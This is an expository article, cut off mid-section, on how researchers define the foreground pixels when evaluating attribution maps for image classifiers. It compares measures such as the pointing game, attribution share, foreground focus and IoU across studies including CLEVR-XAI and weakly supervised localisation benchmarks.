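# Choosing the Foreground When Explaining an Image Model's Decision

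## What "foreground" means in an explanation of an image model

Explainable AI is the field that studies why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. In this field, the foreground of an image is the set of pixels that researchers treat as the object of an explanation, and the background is everything else. Someone has to make this division, for example by tracing the object by hand or by running a second model that marks it. The foreground definition is the rule or tool used to choose the foreground pixels. Two researchers who use the same photograph, model and explanation method can report different findings because their foreground definitions differ.

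The models discussed here are mostly image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers (three per pixel, for red, green and blue) and returns one number, the class score, for each class it can recognise, such as "horse" or "boat". *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier as a backbone that turns the image into features, followed by a head that turns the features into a prediction. The softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations often start from the score before softmax, since the probability of "dog" can rise only because the score for "cat" fell.

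An attribution map gives each pixel or region a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Laid over the image in colour, it becomes a heatmap, and many papers call it a saliency map. There is no single correct way to compute one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that one prediction has to be divided into as many unknown contributions as there are inputs, so infinitely many divisions fit. (A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.) Each method adds its own conditions to pick out one division.

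"Saliency" has another meaning in vision research that is easily confused with this one. There, a saliency model predicts where people will look in a picture, and researchers check its predictions against recordings of eye movements. Such a model does not explain a classifier's decision, and the parts of a picture that draw people's attention can be very different from those that influence a classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised many horse photographs by a source tag, a small piece of text near the edge of about one fifth of the horse photographs. Nobody had noticed the tags before. A good predictor of human gaze would presumably have pointed to the horse.

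### How researchers make an attribution map

Gradient methods use the rate at which the class score changes when some value inside the model changes slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on convolutional networks. In these networks the last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, and each grid holds the strength of some visual pattern at each position. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before softmax, and $Z$ for the number of cells in a grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps:

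$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the class. The result is a coarse grid. For the VGG network it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16-pixel square of a 224-pixel image. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so some of the attribution spills across the edges of any object with fine detail.

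Integrated Gradients gives a score to every input value instead. Its inventors, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a fault in plain gradients. Take a model with a single input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, although the output at 2 differs from the output at 0. The remedy is to add up the gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

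$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over half the line and 0 over the rest, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, on which the score is close to zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still gives the black image as its example. Where a pixel equals the baseline, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero, so the pure black parts of a black dog receive no attribution, however much the classifier depends on them.

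Ablation is more direct. The researcher removes or replaces part of the image, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. If the score for "dog" is 12 with the whole image and 9 with a grey square over the head, the head region gets an attribution of 3. In an early version described by Selvaraju and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus covered patches of an image and classified what was left. The regions may also be superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring similar pixels. Each region requires at least one extra run of the model, whereas Grad-CAM needs a single forward pass and part of a backward one. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

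Vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, offer something that looks like a ready-made map. A typical one cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one further token, the class token, which stands for no part of the image. In every layer each token draws information from all the tokens in proportion to a set of attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. After the last layer the head computes the class scores from the class token. The weights with which the class token draws on the patches form the attention map, usually averaged over the several sets of weights, or heads, in a layer. Unlike a Grad-CAM map it does not depend on the class in question: the same weights go with the score for "dog" and the score for "sofa". (Terms vary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural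 Attention by Excitation Backprop*, speak of attention maps for convolutional networks without such weights. What they compute is an attribution map.)

### What researchers use a foreground for

Perhaps the most familiar use of the foreground is to score attribution methods. A researcher comparing several methods doesn't know what the classifier relied on, so the annotated object stands in for the right answer, and the method whose maps best match the object scores highest. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes this as common practice. This approach assumes that the classifier relied on the object alone. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object that nobody can guarantee this for real photographs. For their own comparison, they generated scenes of simple solids on a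 plain grey surface, where the background holds no information about the answer.

Other researchers trust the map and use it to examine the model. They measure how much of a decision came from the object and how much from its context, such as a boat and the water around it. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used annotated boxes this way in *Analyzing Classifiers*. The calculation can be the same one used to test maps, but it leads to a different conclusion. If only 30% of the attribution falls on the object, a researcher testing the map gives it a low score, while one testing the model concludes that the model relies on the background. Neither can tell from the number alone who is right. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or either from the side effects of altering the image.

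A foreground can also be the part of an image that a researcher removes in a test. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse photographs, and the classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while a second model's decision hardly changed. The tag is the foreground in that test, although no one labelling the photograph would have marked it. The exact border matters more in a removal test than in a heatmap, because a horse-shaped hole still shows the animal's outline, and a rectangular hole also removes some of the field.

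In training, the foreground is the part of the image that the model should learn to use. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser et al., 2025) uses a segmentation model to cut objects out of training images and pastes them onto other backgrounds, so that the model learns to associate the label with the object rather than its usual surroundings. An error in the mask then affects what the model learns, whereas in evaluation it would affect only a score.

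Finally, "foreground" can mean the outline shown to a user, who may want a clear region more than a diffuse heatmap. To draw a box from a Grad-CAM map, Selvaraju and colleagues keep the points above 15% of the map's maximum and enclose the largest connected piece. Here the researcher computes the map first and derives the foreground from it, so raising the threshold shrinks the region without any change in the model.

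### Five measures

Most of the numbers in this literature come from five formulas. Let $R_p\ge 0$ be the attribution of pixel $p$, $F$ the set of foreground pixels, $|F|$ the number of foreground pixels, and $N$ the number of pixels in the image.

The pointing game, due to Zhang and colleagues, uses only the highest point of the map. If that point lies on the foreground the map scores a hit, otherwise a miss, and

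$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

They compute this for each class of object and average the results. A point within 15 pixels of the foreground also counts as a hit, to allow for very coarse maps. The foreground is the annotated box in the PASCAL VOC07 data set and the mask, a pixel-by-pixel marking that follows the object's outline, in COCO. It is easy to score well when objects are large and central. Always pointing to the middle of the picture scores 69.5% on VOC07, but only 27.7% on COCO, where the images are more crowded. Some explanations have no highest point. The method in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* treats each pixel as either inside or outside a region, so it has to add up four regions of different sizes and blur the sum to get a highest point.

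Attribution share takes in the whole map. It is the fraction of the total that falls in the foreground:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{p\in F}R_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N}R_p}$$

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced this measure as the energy-based pointing game, with a box as the foreground, and added that masks should be more accurate. Arras and colleagues use masks and call it relevance mass accuracy. The box version is still often used to compare methods, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors.

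The formula works only on maps without negative values, but some explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, produce many of them. Suppose the foreground holds +60, and the background holds +40 in some places and −60 in others. The total is 40, so the foreground's share is 1.5, although a share can't exceed 1. Dropping the negative values gives 0.6, while using their absolute values gives 0.375. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of reducing a map to one positive number per pixel, found no agreement in the literature on which to use, and reported the best result for each explanation method. Two published shares may therefore differ even if they use the same foreground.

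Share also depends on how big the object is. A map with the same value everywhere has a share of 0.7 whenever the foreground fills 70% of the picture. Foreground focus corrects for this by dividing by area:

$$\text{focus}=\frac{\text{share}}{|F|/N}$$

A uniform map has a focus of 1, and a higher value means that the foreground has more attribution than its area would predict. Nauen and colleagues define focus in this form and compute it with Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, and Integrated Gradients. It equals the mean attribution of a foreground pixel divided by the mean over all pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already used this ratio in 2019, under the name relative relevance, for objects on the screen of a video game. Because the foreground's share of the attribution cannot exceed 1, focus cannot exceed $N/|F|$. The maximum is 2 for an object that fills half the picture and 100 for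 one that fills a hundredth of it.

The outside-inside ratio of Bach and colleagues compares the background directly with the foreground, per pixel:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{N-|F|}\sum_{p\notin F}R_p}{\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{p\in F}R_p}$$

Here a low number means that the attribution is concentrated on the object. At 1, attribution is equally dense on the object and the background. Above 1, it is denser on the background, which Bach and colleagues interpret as heavy use of context. They warn that the boxes make the result less precise. For example, a box around an aeroplane photographed at a slant during take-off contains a lot of sky, and attribution on that sky counts as attribution on the plane.

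Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions and not a region with a map. For regions $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. To apply it to an attribution map, a researcher must first threshold the map. Arras and colleagues object that IoU rewards maps that cover the whole object, even though the classifier may well have relied on only part of it. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this objection. With the same network design, a version of their method that picks out the most distinctive part of an object scored 85.1% in the pointing game on VOC07, against 79.3% for the plain version. When the task was to draw a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 on ImageNet images, the distinctive-part version failed on 57.0% of them and the plain version on 38.7%. A method's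 rank therefore depends on whether a study measures pointing or outlining.

### The measures on a 100-pixel image

These numbers depend on the choice of foreground. For example, an image might have 100 pixels and an attribution map that is positive everywhere and totals 100 units. The object's outline encloses 20 pixels, which hold 50 units. The box around the object encloses 40 pixels, which hold 70 units. The region with the highest attention weights has 10 pixels, which hold 40 units.

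| Foreground | Pixels | Units | Attribution share | Foreground focus | Outside-inside ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's outline | 20 | 50 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Box | 40 | 70 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Most attended region | 10 | 40 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.17 |

The box holds 70 of the 100 units, so its share is 0.70. It covers 40% of the pixels, so its focus is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. The 40 pixels inside the box average 1.75 units each and the 60 outside average 0.5, so the ratio of outside to inside is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29.

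The box has the highest share and the lowest focus because of the 20 extra pixels between the outline and the edge of the box. These pixels hold 20 units, one apiece, which is the average for the image. On a positive map, extra pixels can only raise the share, so a box's share is always at least as high as that of the outline inside it. Extra pixels lower the focus whenever their average is below that of the pixels already counted, which was 2.5 in this case. Two laboratories with the same map from the same model could therefore report different results, with 70% of the attribution falling on the object if they used the box and 50% if they used the outline.

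The small attended region has the lowest share and the highest focus. Its highest possible focus is 10, against 2.5 for the box, so part of its lead comes from size alone. If the researcher had picked the ten strongest pixels of the attribution map itself, a focus of at least 1 would have been guaranteed. The region was instead chosen using attention weights, which are a separate quantity, so its focus of 4.0 is a finding of some kind, though both quantities come from the same model.

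Focus and the outside-inside ratio rank the three regions in the table in the same order, but the two measures can disagree. A foreground that covers half an image and has a share of 0.9 has a focus of 1.8 and a ratio of 0.11. One that covers a tenth of the image and has a share of 0.4 has a focus of 4.0 and a ratio of 0.17. The smaller region has the better focus, but the larger one has the better (lower) ratio. A study that compares foregrounds of different sizes is easier to interpret if it reports share and area, because readers can calculate focus and the ratio from them.

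IoU is little help in choosing between the regions. The outline lies inside the box, so their IoU is 20/40, or 0.5. If the attended region lies wholly inside the outline, its IoU with the outline is 10/20, also 0.5, even though the box is twice the size of the object and the attended region is half the object's size. In the pointing game, the outline and the box both score a hit if the map's peak is on the object.

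The formulas give no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. That choice has to rest on a view of what the explanation is for, and the literature contains four. The first takes the foreground to be the object as a person annotated it, because the class label is a human word for that object. The second extends this to images that nobody has annotated by accepting the region returned by a segmentation model or an open-vocabulary detection model, which finds objects named in free text. The third uses the area that the model under study attends to, regardless of what a person would call the object. The fourth counts only the pixels on which the output depends, meaning those whose removal changes the answer or whose presence is enough to keep it.

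## The object as a person annotated it

To annotate an object, a person who knows what "sheep" or "boat" means uses a box or a mask to mark the pixels the word applies to.

The main argument for this approach is that the annotator never sees the model, so the annotation can't depend on it. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a foreground computed from that classifier may well consist of water, and the attribution will appear to fall in the right place. A person asked to annotate the boat will still mark the boat. The same annotations can also be used for any number of models and attribution methods, and differences between their scores can't come from the foreground. People who know nothing about the model can understand that a third of the attribution is on the boat, and most will have a view on whether that is enough.

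### Two classifiers and one set of boxes

In 2015 Bach and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older and very different design. A Fisher-vector classifier compares many small patches of a picture with a stock of typical patches, records how they deviate on average, and passes the resulting list of numbers to a linear classifier. It has no attention weights or convolutional layers, so a foreground taken from inside one model would have had no counterpart in the other. The annotated boxes of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images applied equally to both.

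They made the attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and works back through the model. At each step it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, until all of it lies on the pixels. They first checked the maps for the Fisher-vector classifier by replacing image regions with noise, starting with those that had the most attribution. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

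On boats, the two models had fairly similar average precision, 70.9% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 77.2% for the network. But most of the Fisher-vector classifier's attribution lay on the water below the boat, while most of the network's lay on the boat. Over all 20 classes, the Fisher-vector classifier generally had the higher outside-inside ratio, a sign of heavier use of context. Its ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, and also for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which all appear in similar rooms. It was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues explain that these three appear on the same streets, so the surroundings don't help tell them apart.

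Average precision alone would not have revealed the difference on boats. Bach and colleagues expected the Fisher-vector classifier to do much worse on boats photographed out of the water, but did not test this.

Their sheep photographs show a limit of the method. The Fisher-vector classifier had a good (low) ratio for sheep even though it responded mainly to the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape. The network used the outline and was far more accurate (74.0% against 49.6%). Because the wool and the outline both lie inside the box, an annotation of the whole object can separate the object from its context but can't show which property of the object the model used.

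### Boxes and masks

Many data sets contain only boxes because masks are expensive to collect, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. A box includes some background unless the object fills it. How much this matters depends on where the model's attribution lies. A recent paper on vision transformers allows a direct comparison.

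Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, changed how a transformer computes its attention weights. The usual weights are largest for the most similar patches. Their version also computes a second set that is largest for the least similar patches, subtracts a multiple of it from the first, and rescales the result. To test whether this makes a model concentrate on objects, they trained object detectors with and without the change, and a third with an earlier subtraction method called differential attention. These detectors take information from a limited number of sampled points in the image, each with a weight. On images from the COCO data set, they measured the fraction of the weight that fell inside the annotated object's mask and the fraction that fell inside its box.

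| Detector | Share by mask | Share by box | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 42.5% | 62.3% | 19.8 |
| Differential attention | 39.4% | 57.9% | 18.5 |
| Inhibited attention | 44.6% | 63.8% | 19.2 |

The three detectors rank in the same order with the box as with the mask, because the box adds nearly 20 points to each of them. But the box figures would mislead anyone who wanted to know how much of the weight was on the object, since they show all three detectors relying mostly on the object when the mask figures show that none of them does.

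For classifiers, van der Wal and colleagues used only masks. They chose their measure, Attention-on-Objects, over a box-based one because boxes are coarser. Its masks come from ImageNet-S, a part of the ImageNet data set annotated pixel by pixel. They describe the measure as the ratio of attention on the object to attention on the background, but their formula divides attention on the object by the total for the whole image, which makes it the attribution share. A share of 0.6 is equivalent to a ratio of 1.5. They score a relevance map computed for the class, not the raw attention weights.

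They then recompute the share using only the stronger parts of the map. At a cut-off of 80%, for example, they first set every value below 80% of the map's maximum to zero. Over about 12,500 validation images, the inhibited model had a higher share than the ordinary one at every cut-off, and the gap exceeded 25 percentage points at high cut-offs, so the strongest parts of the ordinary model's map often lay outside the object. The two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 79.0% and 78.9%, so here too, comparing the maps with the annotation revealed a difference that accuracy did not.

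Some studies leave out images with large foregrounds. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), who proposed an attribution method based on an information bottleneck, scored it only on images whose box covered less than 33% of the picture. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) used masks and kept images in which the object filled less than 70% of the picture. This left 3,602 images (89%) from one data set and 10,149 (82%) from another.

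Because of these limits, a uniform map has a share below 0.33 on every image Schulz and colleagues kept, but it can reach almost 0.70 on those Adhikari and Mopuri kept. Average shares from the two kinds of study therefore wouldn't be comparable even if both had used masks. A strict limit also removes close-ups, which give the model little background to use, so it may make reliance on context look more common than it is in the full data set.

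### Turning a map into an outline

Annotated boxes also allow a stricter test, in which the researcher uses a threshold to draw a box from the map and compares it with the annotated box by IoU. The test comes from weakly supervised object localisation, the task of finding an object with a classifier trained on labels that name the object but don't give its position. The score depends on the threshold as well as the foreground.

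The usual procedure, as Choe and colleagues describe it, resembles the one Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes from Grad-CAM maps. The researcher first rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, then applies a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.2. The resulting box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. An image consists of a single row of ten pixels, and the object occupies the first six. The first method gives these scores:

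$$1,\ 0.64,\ 0.16,\ 0.16,\ 0.09,\ 0.09,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0,\ 0$$

At a threshold of 0.2 only two pixels remain, the IoU is 2/6 or 0.33, and the method fails. A second method gives the square roots of the same scores:

$$1,\ 0.8,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0$$

Now six pixels remain, and the IoU is 1. The second map contains no new information, since it puts the pixels in the same order. With a threshold of 0.05, the first method would also have had an IoU of 1.

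Choe and colleagues suspected that several years of reported progress had come about in this way. The starting point for the field was class activation mapping (CAM), which Grad-CAM generalises. Later methods tried to spread the map over more of the object, since CAM tends to pick out its most distinctive part, such as a duck's face. Published accuracy had risen from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a data set of bird photographs. To remove the effect of the threshold, Choe and colleagues gave each method its best one. For $M$ images with maps $s_n$ and annotated boxes $B_n$,

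$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}=\max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{box}(s_n,\tau),B_n)\ge 0.5\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For data with masks they used pixel average precision. At each threshold they computed precision, the fraction of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall, the fraction of the object's pixels that the threshold selects. The final score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so again no single threshold decides it. Both measures give the two maps in the example the same score.

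They retested CAM and five later methods on three network designs and three data sets, giving each method the same number of annotated images for tuning. CAM averaged 63.8%, and the later methods ranged from 1.1 points below that to 0.2 above. Most of the reported progress had disappeared. Among the reasons they gave were the threshold and earlier studies' use of different training settings and different amounts of annotated data for tuning. A blob placed in the middle of every picture scored 52.3%, and a simple model trained directly on the five or ten annotated images per class that the other methods had used for tuning scored 75.7%.

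Their retest did not include gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. But the threshold argument applies to any map, so it is a reason to prefer measures that need no threshold, such as attribution share, when comparing explanations.

Choe and colleagues also show that a good threshold does not always exist. They imagine a classifier that gives the exact probability of the label "duck" for any small patch of an image. Many duck photographs show water but few show the duck's feet, so a patch of water is stronger evidence for "duck" than a patch showing feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Thresholding recovers the annotated object only if every part of the object is at least as strong evidence for the class as every part of the background.

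### Which objects count: CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using artificial scenes in their test set, CLEVR-XAI. Each of its 10,000 scenes contains three to ten solids, which come in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes. The model receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and chooses among 28 possible answers. The question determines which object matters, so the foreground of a scene can change with the question.

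Arras and colleagues made exact masks without drawing them by hand. They rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object. They still had to decide which objects to count, so they prepared several selections for others to compare.

Each of the 39,761 simple questions asks about one property of one object and has two masks. One mask contains only the target object, and the other contains every object in the scene. The second is a weak check that the attribution falls on objects rather than on the empty grey surface.

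The 100,000 complex questions involve comparisons, counting and positions, and which objects are relevant to them is a matter of interpretation. The generator stores each question as a small program, a chain of steps that select objects or read their properties. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, finds a small brown sphere among them, and then selects the other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere, because it is the only object the question has to identify uniquely. The next mask adds the three other small objects. A third adds a large purple cylinder, which is not part of the answer but is selected in the program's first step because it is shiny. The widest mask again contains everything in the scene.

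Arras and colleagues scored each map by its attribution share (their relevance mass accuracy) and by relevance rank accuracy, which ignores the size of the attributions and uses only their order. If the foreground $F$ has $K$ pixels, and $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ pixels with the highest attribution, then

$$\text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|T_K\cap F|}{K}$$

For an object of 500 pixels, the researcher takes the 500 pixels with the highest values in the map. If 360 of them lie on the object, the rank accuracy is 0.72. A few extreme values in the background can badly distort the attribution share but barely affect the rank accuracy.

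Rank accuracy is also closely related to IoU. $T_K$ and $F$ each have $K$ pixels, so if the rank accuracy is $r$, they share $rK$ pixels and together cover $2K-rK$. Their IoU is therefore $r/(2-r)$, which is 0.56 when $r$ is 0.72. Rank accuracy in effect solves the threshold problem by using a threshold for each image that makes the selected region as large as the object.

The model under test was a relation network, a convolutional network with an added part that uses the question to compare pairs of positions in the image. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The attribution methods included several not yet described. Excitation Backprop, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is equivalent to LRP with one particular setting. Deconvnet and Guided Backprop change how the gradient passes back through the ReLU steps, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM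 map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. The table gives the mean scores on simple questions that the model answered correctly.

| Method | Share, target object | Share, all objects | Rank accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
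| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

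Every method necessarily has a higher share on the wider mask, but the increases are unequal. LRP's share is 0.14 higher than that of Integrated Gradients when only the target object counts, but 0.01 lower when all objects count. Integrated Gradients puts almost none of its attribution on the grey surface but quite a lot on objects other than the target. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the network used those objects, which the masks don't show.

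Rank accuracy, by contrast, can fall when the mask grows. SmoothGrad's score drops from 0.49 to 0.34. A wider mask means a larger $K$, so the score includes lower-ranked pixels, and for SmoothGrad many of these lie in the background. Grad-CAM rises from last of the eleven to sixth.

Arras and colleagues say the order of the methods is largely the same for both masks. This is a fair description of the shares and of the three leading methods under either measure, but not of the middle and lower half of the rank-accuracy columns.

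The complex questions show the change in smaller steps. As the mask widens from the uniquely identified objects to the whole scene, LRP's share rises from 0.82 to 0.84, 0.91 and 0.96, while Integrated Gradients' share rises from 0.67 to 0.70, 0.87 and 0.97. LRP leads by about 0.15 under the two narrowest masks but by only 0.04 under the third. A researcher who tested only with the widest mask would have concluded that the two methods were equally good.

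The size of the target also affects how the methods rank. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions whose target covered at least 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's share rose from 0.49 to 0.82, and it moved from eighth place to fourth. Guided Backprop's share rose from 0.58 to 0.76, but it fell to ninth. Limits on object size like those in the previous section can therefore change which method looks best. Most of those limits favour small objects, where the differences between methods are larger.

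All these scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the target-object mask. For Integrated Gradients they chose a grey baseline, because the usual black one gave a share of only 0.27. The choice of baseline made more difference to this method than any change of mask.

Arras and colleagues also tested the assumption that the target object is the right foreground. A question about an object's colour can be answered only from the object itself, so attribution elsewhere would be hard to defend. If the network used the surroundings for other kinds of question, the scores on colour questions should have been clearly higher. They were nearly the same, with LRP's share going from 0.85 to 0.87. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which can reveal whether an object is a cube or a sphere. Someone therefore had to decide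 that a shadow is not part of the object, even though the scene is artificial and the outlines are exact.

### Where the edge should be

In *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the exact position of a mask's edge in a different task, few-shot segmentation. In this task, a model receives a few example images in which a person has marked an object, and it has to outline the same kind of object in a new image. Their method, Affinity Explainer (AffEx), uses the similarity scores that the model computes between the images to show which pixels in the examples the new outline depended on. It counts pixels inside the annotated mask in favour of the object and pixels outside it against.

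Each position in the model's internal grid draws on an area of the image, so a mask with a sharp edge gives a negative sign to useful evidence just outside the object's outline. De Marinis and colleagues therefore tried blurring the mask, with and without enlarging it first. They scored each version by keeping only the 1% of example pixels with the highest attribution and measuring how many percentage points the mean IoU of the model's outlines fell. A lower score is better.

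| Mask in AffEx | Loss with 1% of pixels |
|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 12.01 |
| Blurred | 13.90 |
| Enlarged, then blurred | 11.56 |
| No mask | 13.78 |

Blurring the mask without enlarging it cancelled the whole benefit of having a mask, because blurring weakens the mask over small objects. Enlarging the mask by 15 pixels on every side before blurring it more than made up for the loss. The figures come from one model and one data set with five examples per class, and De Marinis and colleagues call the differences small. They chose the enlarged version mainly because its maps look more coherent.

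In the same experiment, random attributions gave a loss of 55.24, and the annotated mask with a little random noise, used as an attribution map, gave 35.65. The mask beat five of the seven established attribution methods that De Marinis and colleagues had adapted to the task, including Integrated Gradients at 45.01. A person's outline was therefore a better guide to the important pixels than most of the established methods, which examine the model. This result may not carry over to classifiers, because the model in this task takes the outline as an input and a classifier does not. Still, AffEx improved on the mask alone by 24 points, ten times the largest difference between the three edges. Most of what it found was about which pixels inside the outline mattered.

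### Parts and context

The most common objection to using the annotated object as the foreground is that a model may use only part of the object, or may also use what surrounds it. A classifier may recognise a dog by its face, in which case a correct map will not highlight the legs.

How serious this is depends on the measure. IoU penalises such a map heavily, but attribution share does not penalise it at all, because a map that lies entirely on the face has a share of 1. Rank accuracy reaches 1 only when every pixel of the object ranks above every pixel of the background, so it does require the attribution to fill the outline, although Arras and colleagues say that neither of their measures does. Suppose a dog covers 1,000 pixels and its face 200. If the face takes the top 200 places and only 100 of the next 800 pixels fall on the rest of the dog, the rank accuracy is 0.3, even if the face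 holds 90% of the attribution.

De Marinis and colleagues describe a case in which the full outline made the model's output worse. A person had marked a whole elephant in the example image. In the new image the elephant's face was hidden, and the model outlined the elephant but also several zebras. The AffEx map for the model's outline highlighted the face and back of the example elephant, while the map for the correct outline highlighted only the back. When the researchers reduced the annotation to the back, the model kept the elephant and dropped some of the zebras. In this one example, the original annotation marked the elephant accurately but was the wrong foreground for the comparison.

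Context is harder to accommodate, because using it well may not be a flaw in a model. Adhikari and Mopuri measured how much several ImageNet models depend on context by cutting out objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 95.9% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.6% with a background from another image of the same class and to 83.8% with one from a random class. With the background blacked out, its accuracy was 88.1%. The object alone was therefore enough in most cases, but the background clearly influenced some of the answers.

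For those images, an accurate map would score lower in a test against the annotated object than a map from a method that highlighted objects regardless of what the model did.

The objection is much weaker when the aim is to describe a model. Bach and colleagues could report that one of their classifiers relied on water without assuming that it should ignore water. They needed only a fixed boundary between boat and water, and an attribution method they could trust. The second condition is harder to meet. Adhikari and Mopuri found that even backgrounds containing no information received more attribution than expected.

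## The region returned by a segmentation or open-vocabulary detection model

Annotated masks exist for only a small part of what a classifier can recognise. *A Simple Framework for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation and Detection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports masks for 133 categories in about 100,000 COCO images, and boxes for 365 categories in about 1.7 million Objects365 images. ImageNet alone has 1,000 classes. To study other classes or new images, a researcher must either hire annotators or use a second model to mark the objects.

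The reason to use the second model is that it can mark any number of images, for any class that has a name, given enough computing time. Like a human annotator, it has no access to the classifier under study. But the researcher has to choose a prompt and a threshold, and the second model makes its own mistakes.

### From a class name to a mask

The usual pipeline joins two models. *Grounding DINO* (2023) introduced an open-vocabulary detector, which draws boxes around the objects named in a phrase. *Grounded SAM* (2024) combined this detector with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a promptable segmenter that turns a point or a box into a mask.

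The researcher first turns the class name into a text prompt. The name alone can be ambiguous, because ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. The detector compares the prompt with candidate regions of the image and returns boxes, each with a confidence score. The researcher discards the boxes that score below some threshold and passes the rest to SAM, which outlines the main object in each. SAM does not need the class name, so if the detector has put a box round the wrong object, SAM will outline that object equally well.

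The last step is to merge the masks. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, so the natural foreground is everything the label could refer to. If box $b_i$ has confidence $c_i$ and SAM turns it into the mask $M(b_i)$, then with threshold $t$ the foreground is

$$F=\bigcup_{i:\,c_i\ge t}M(b_i)$$

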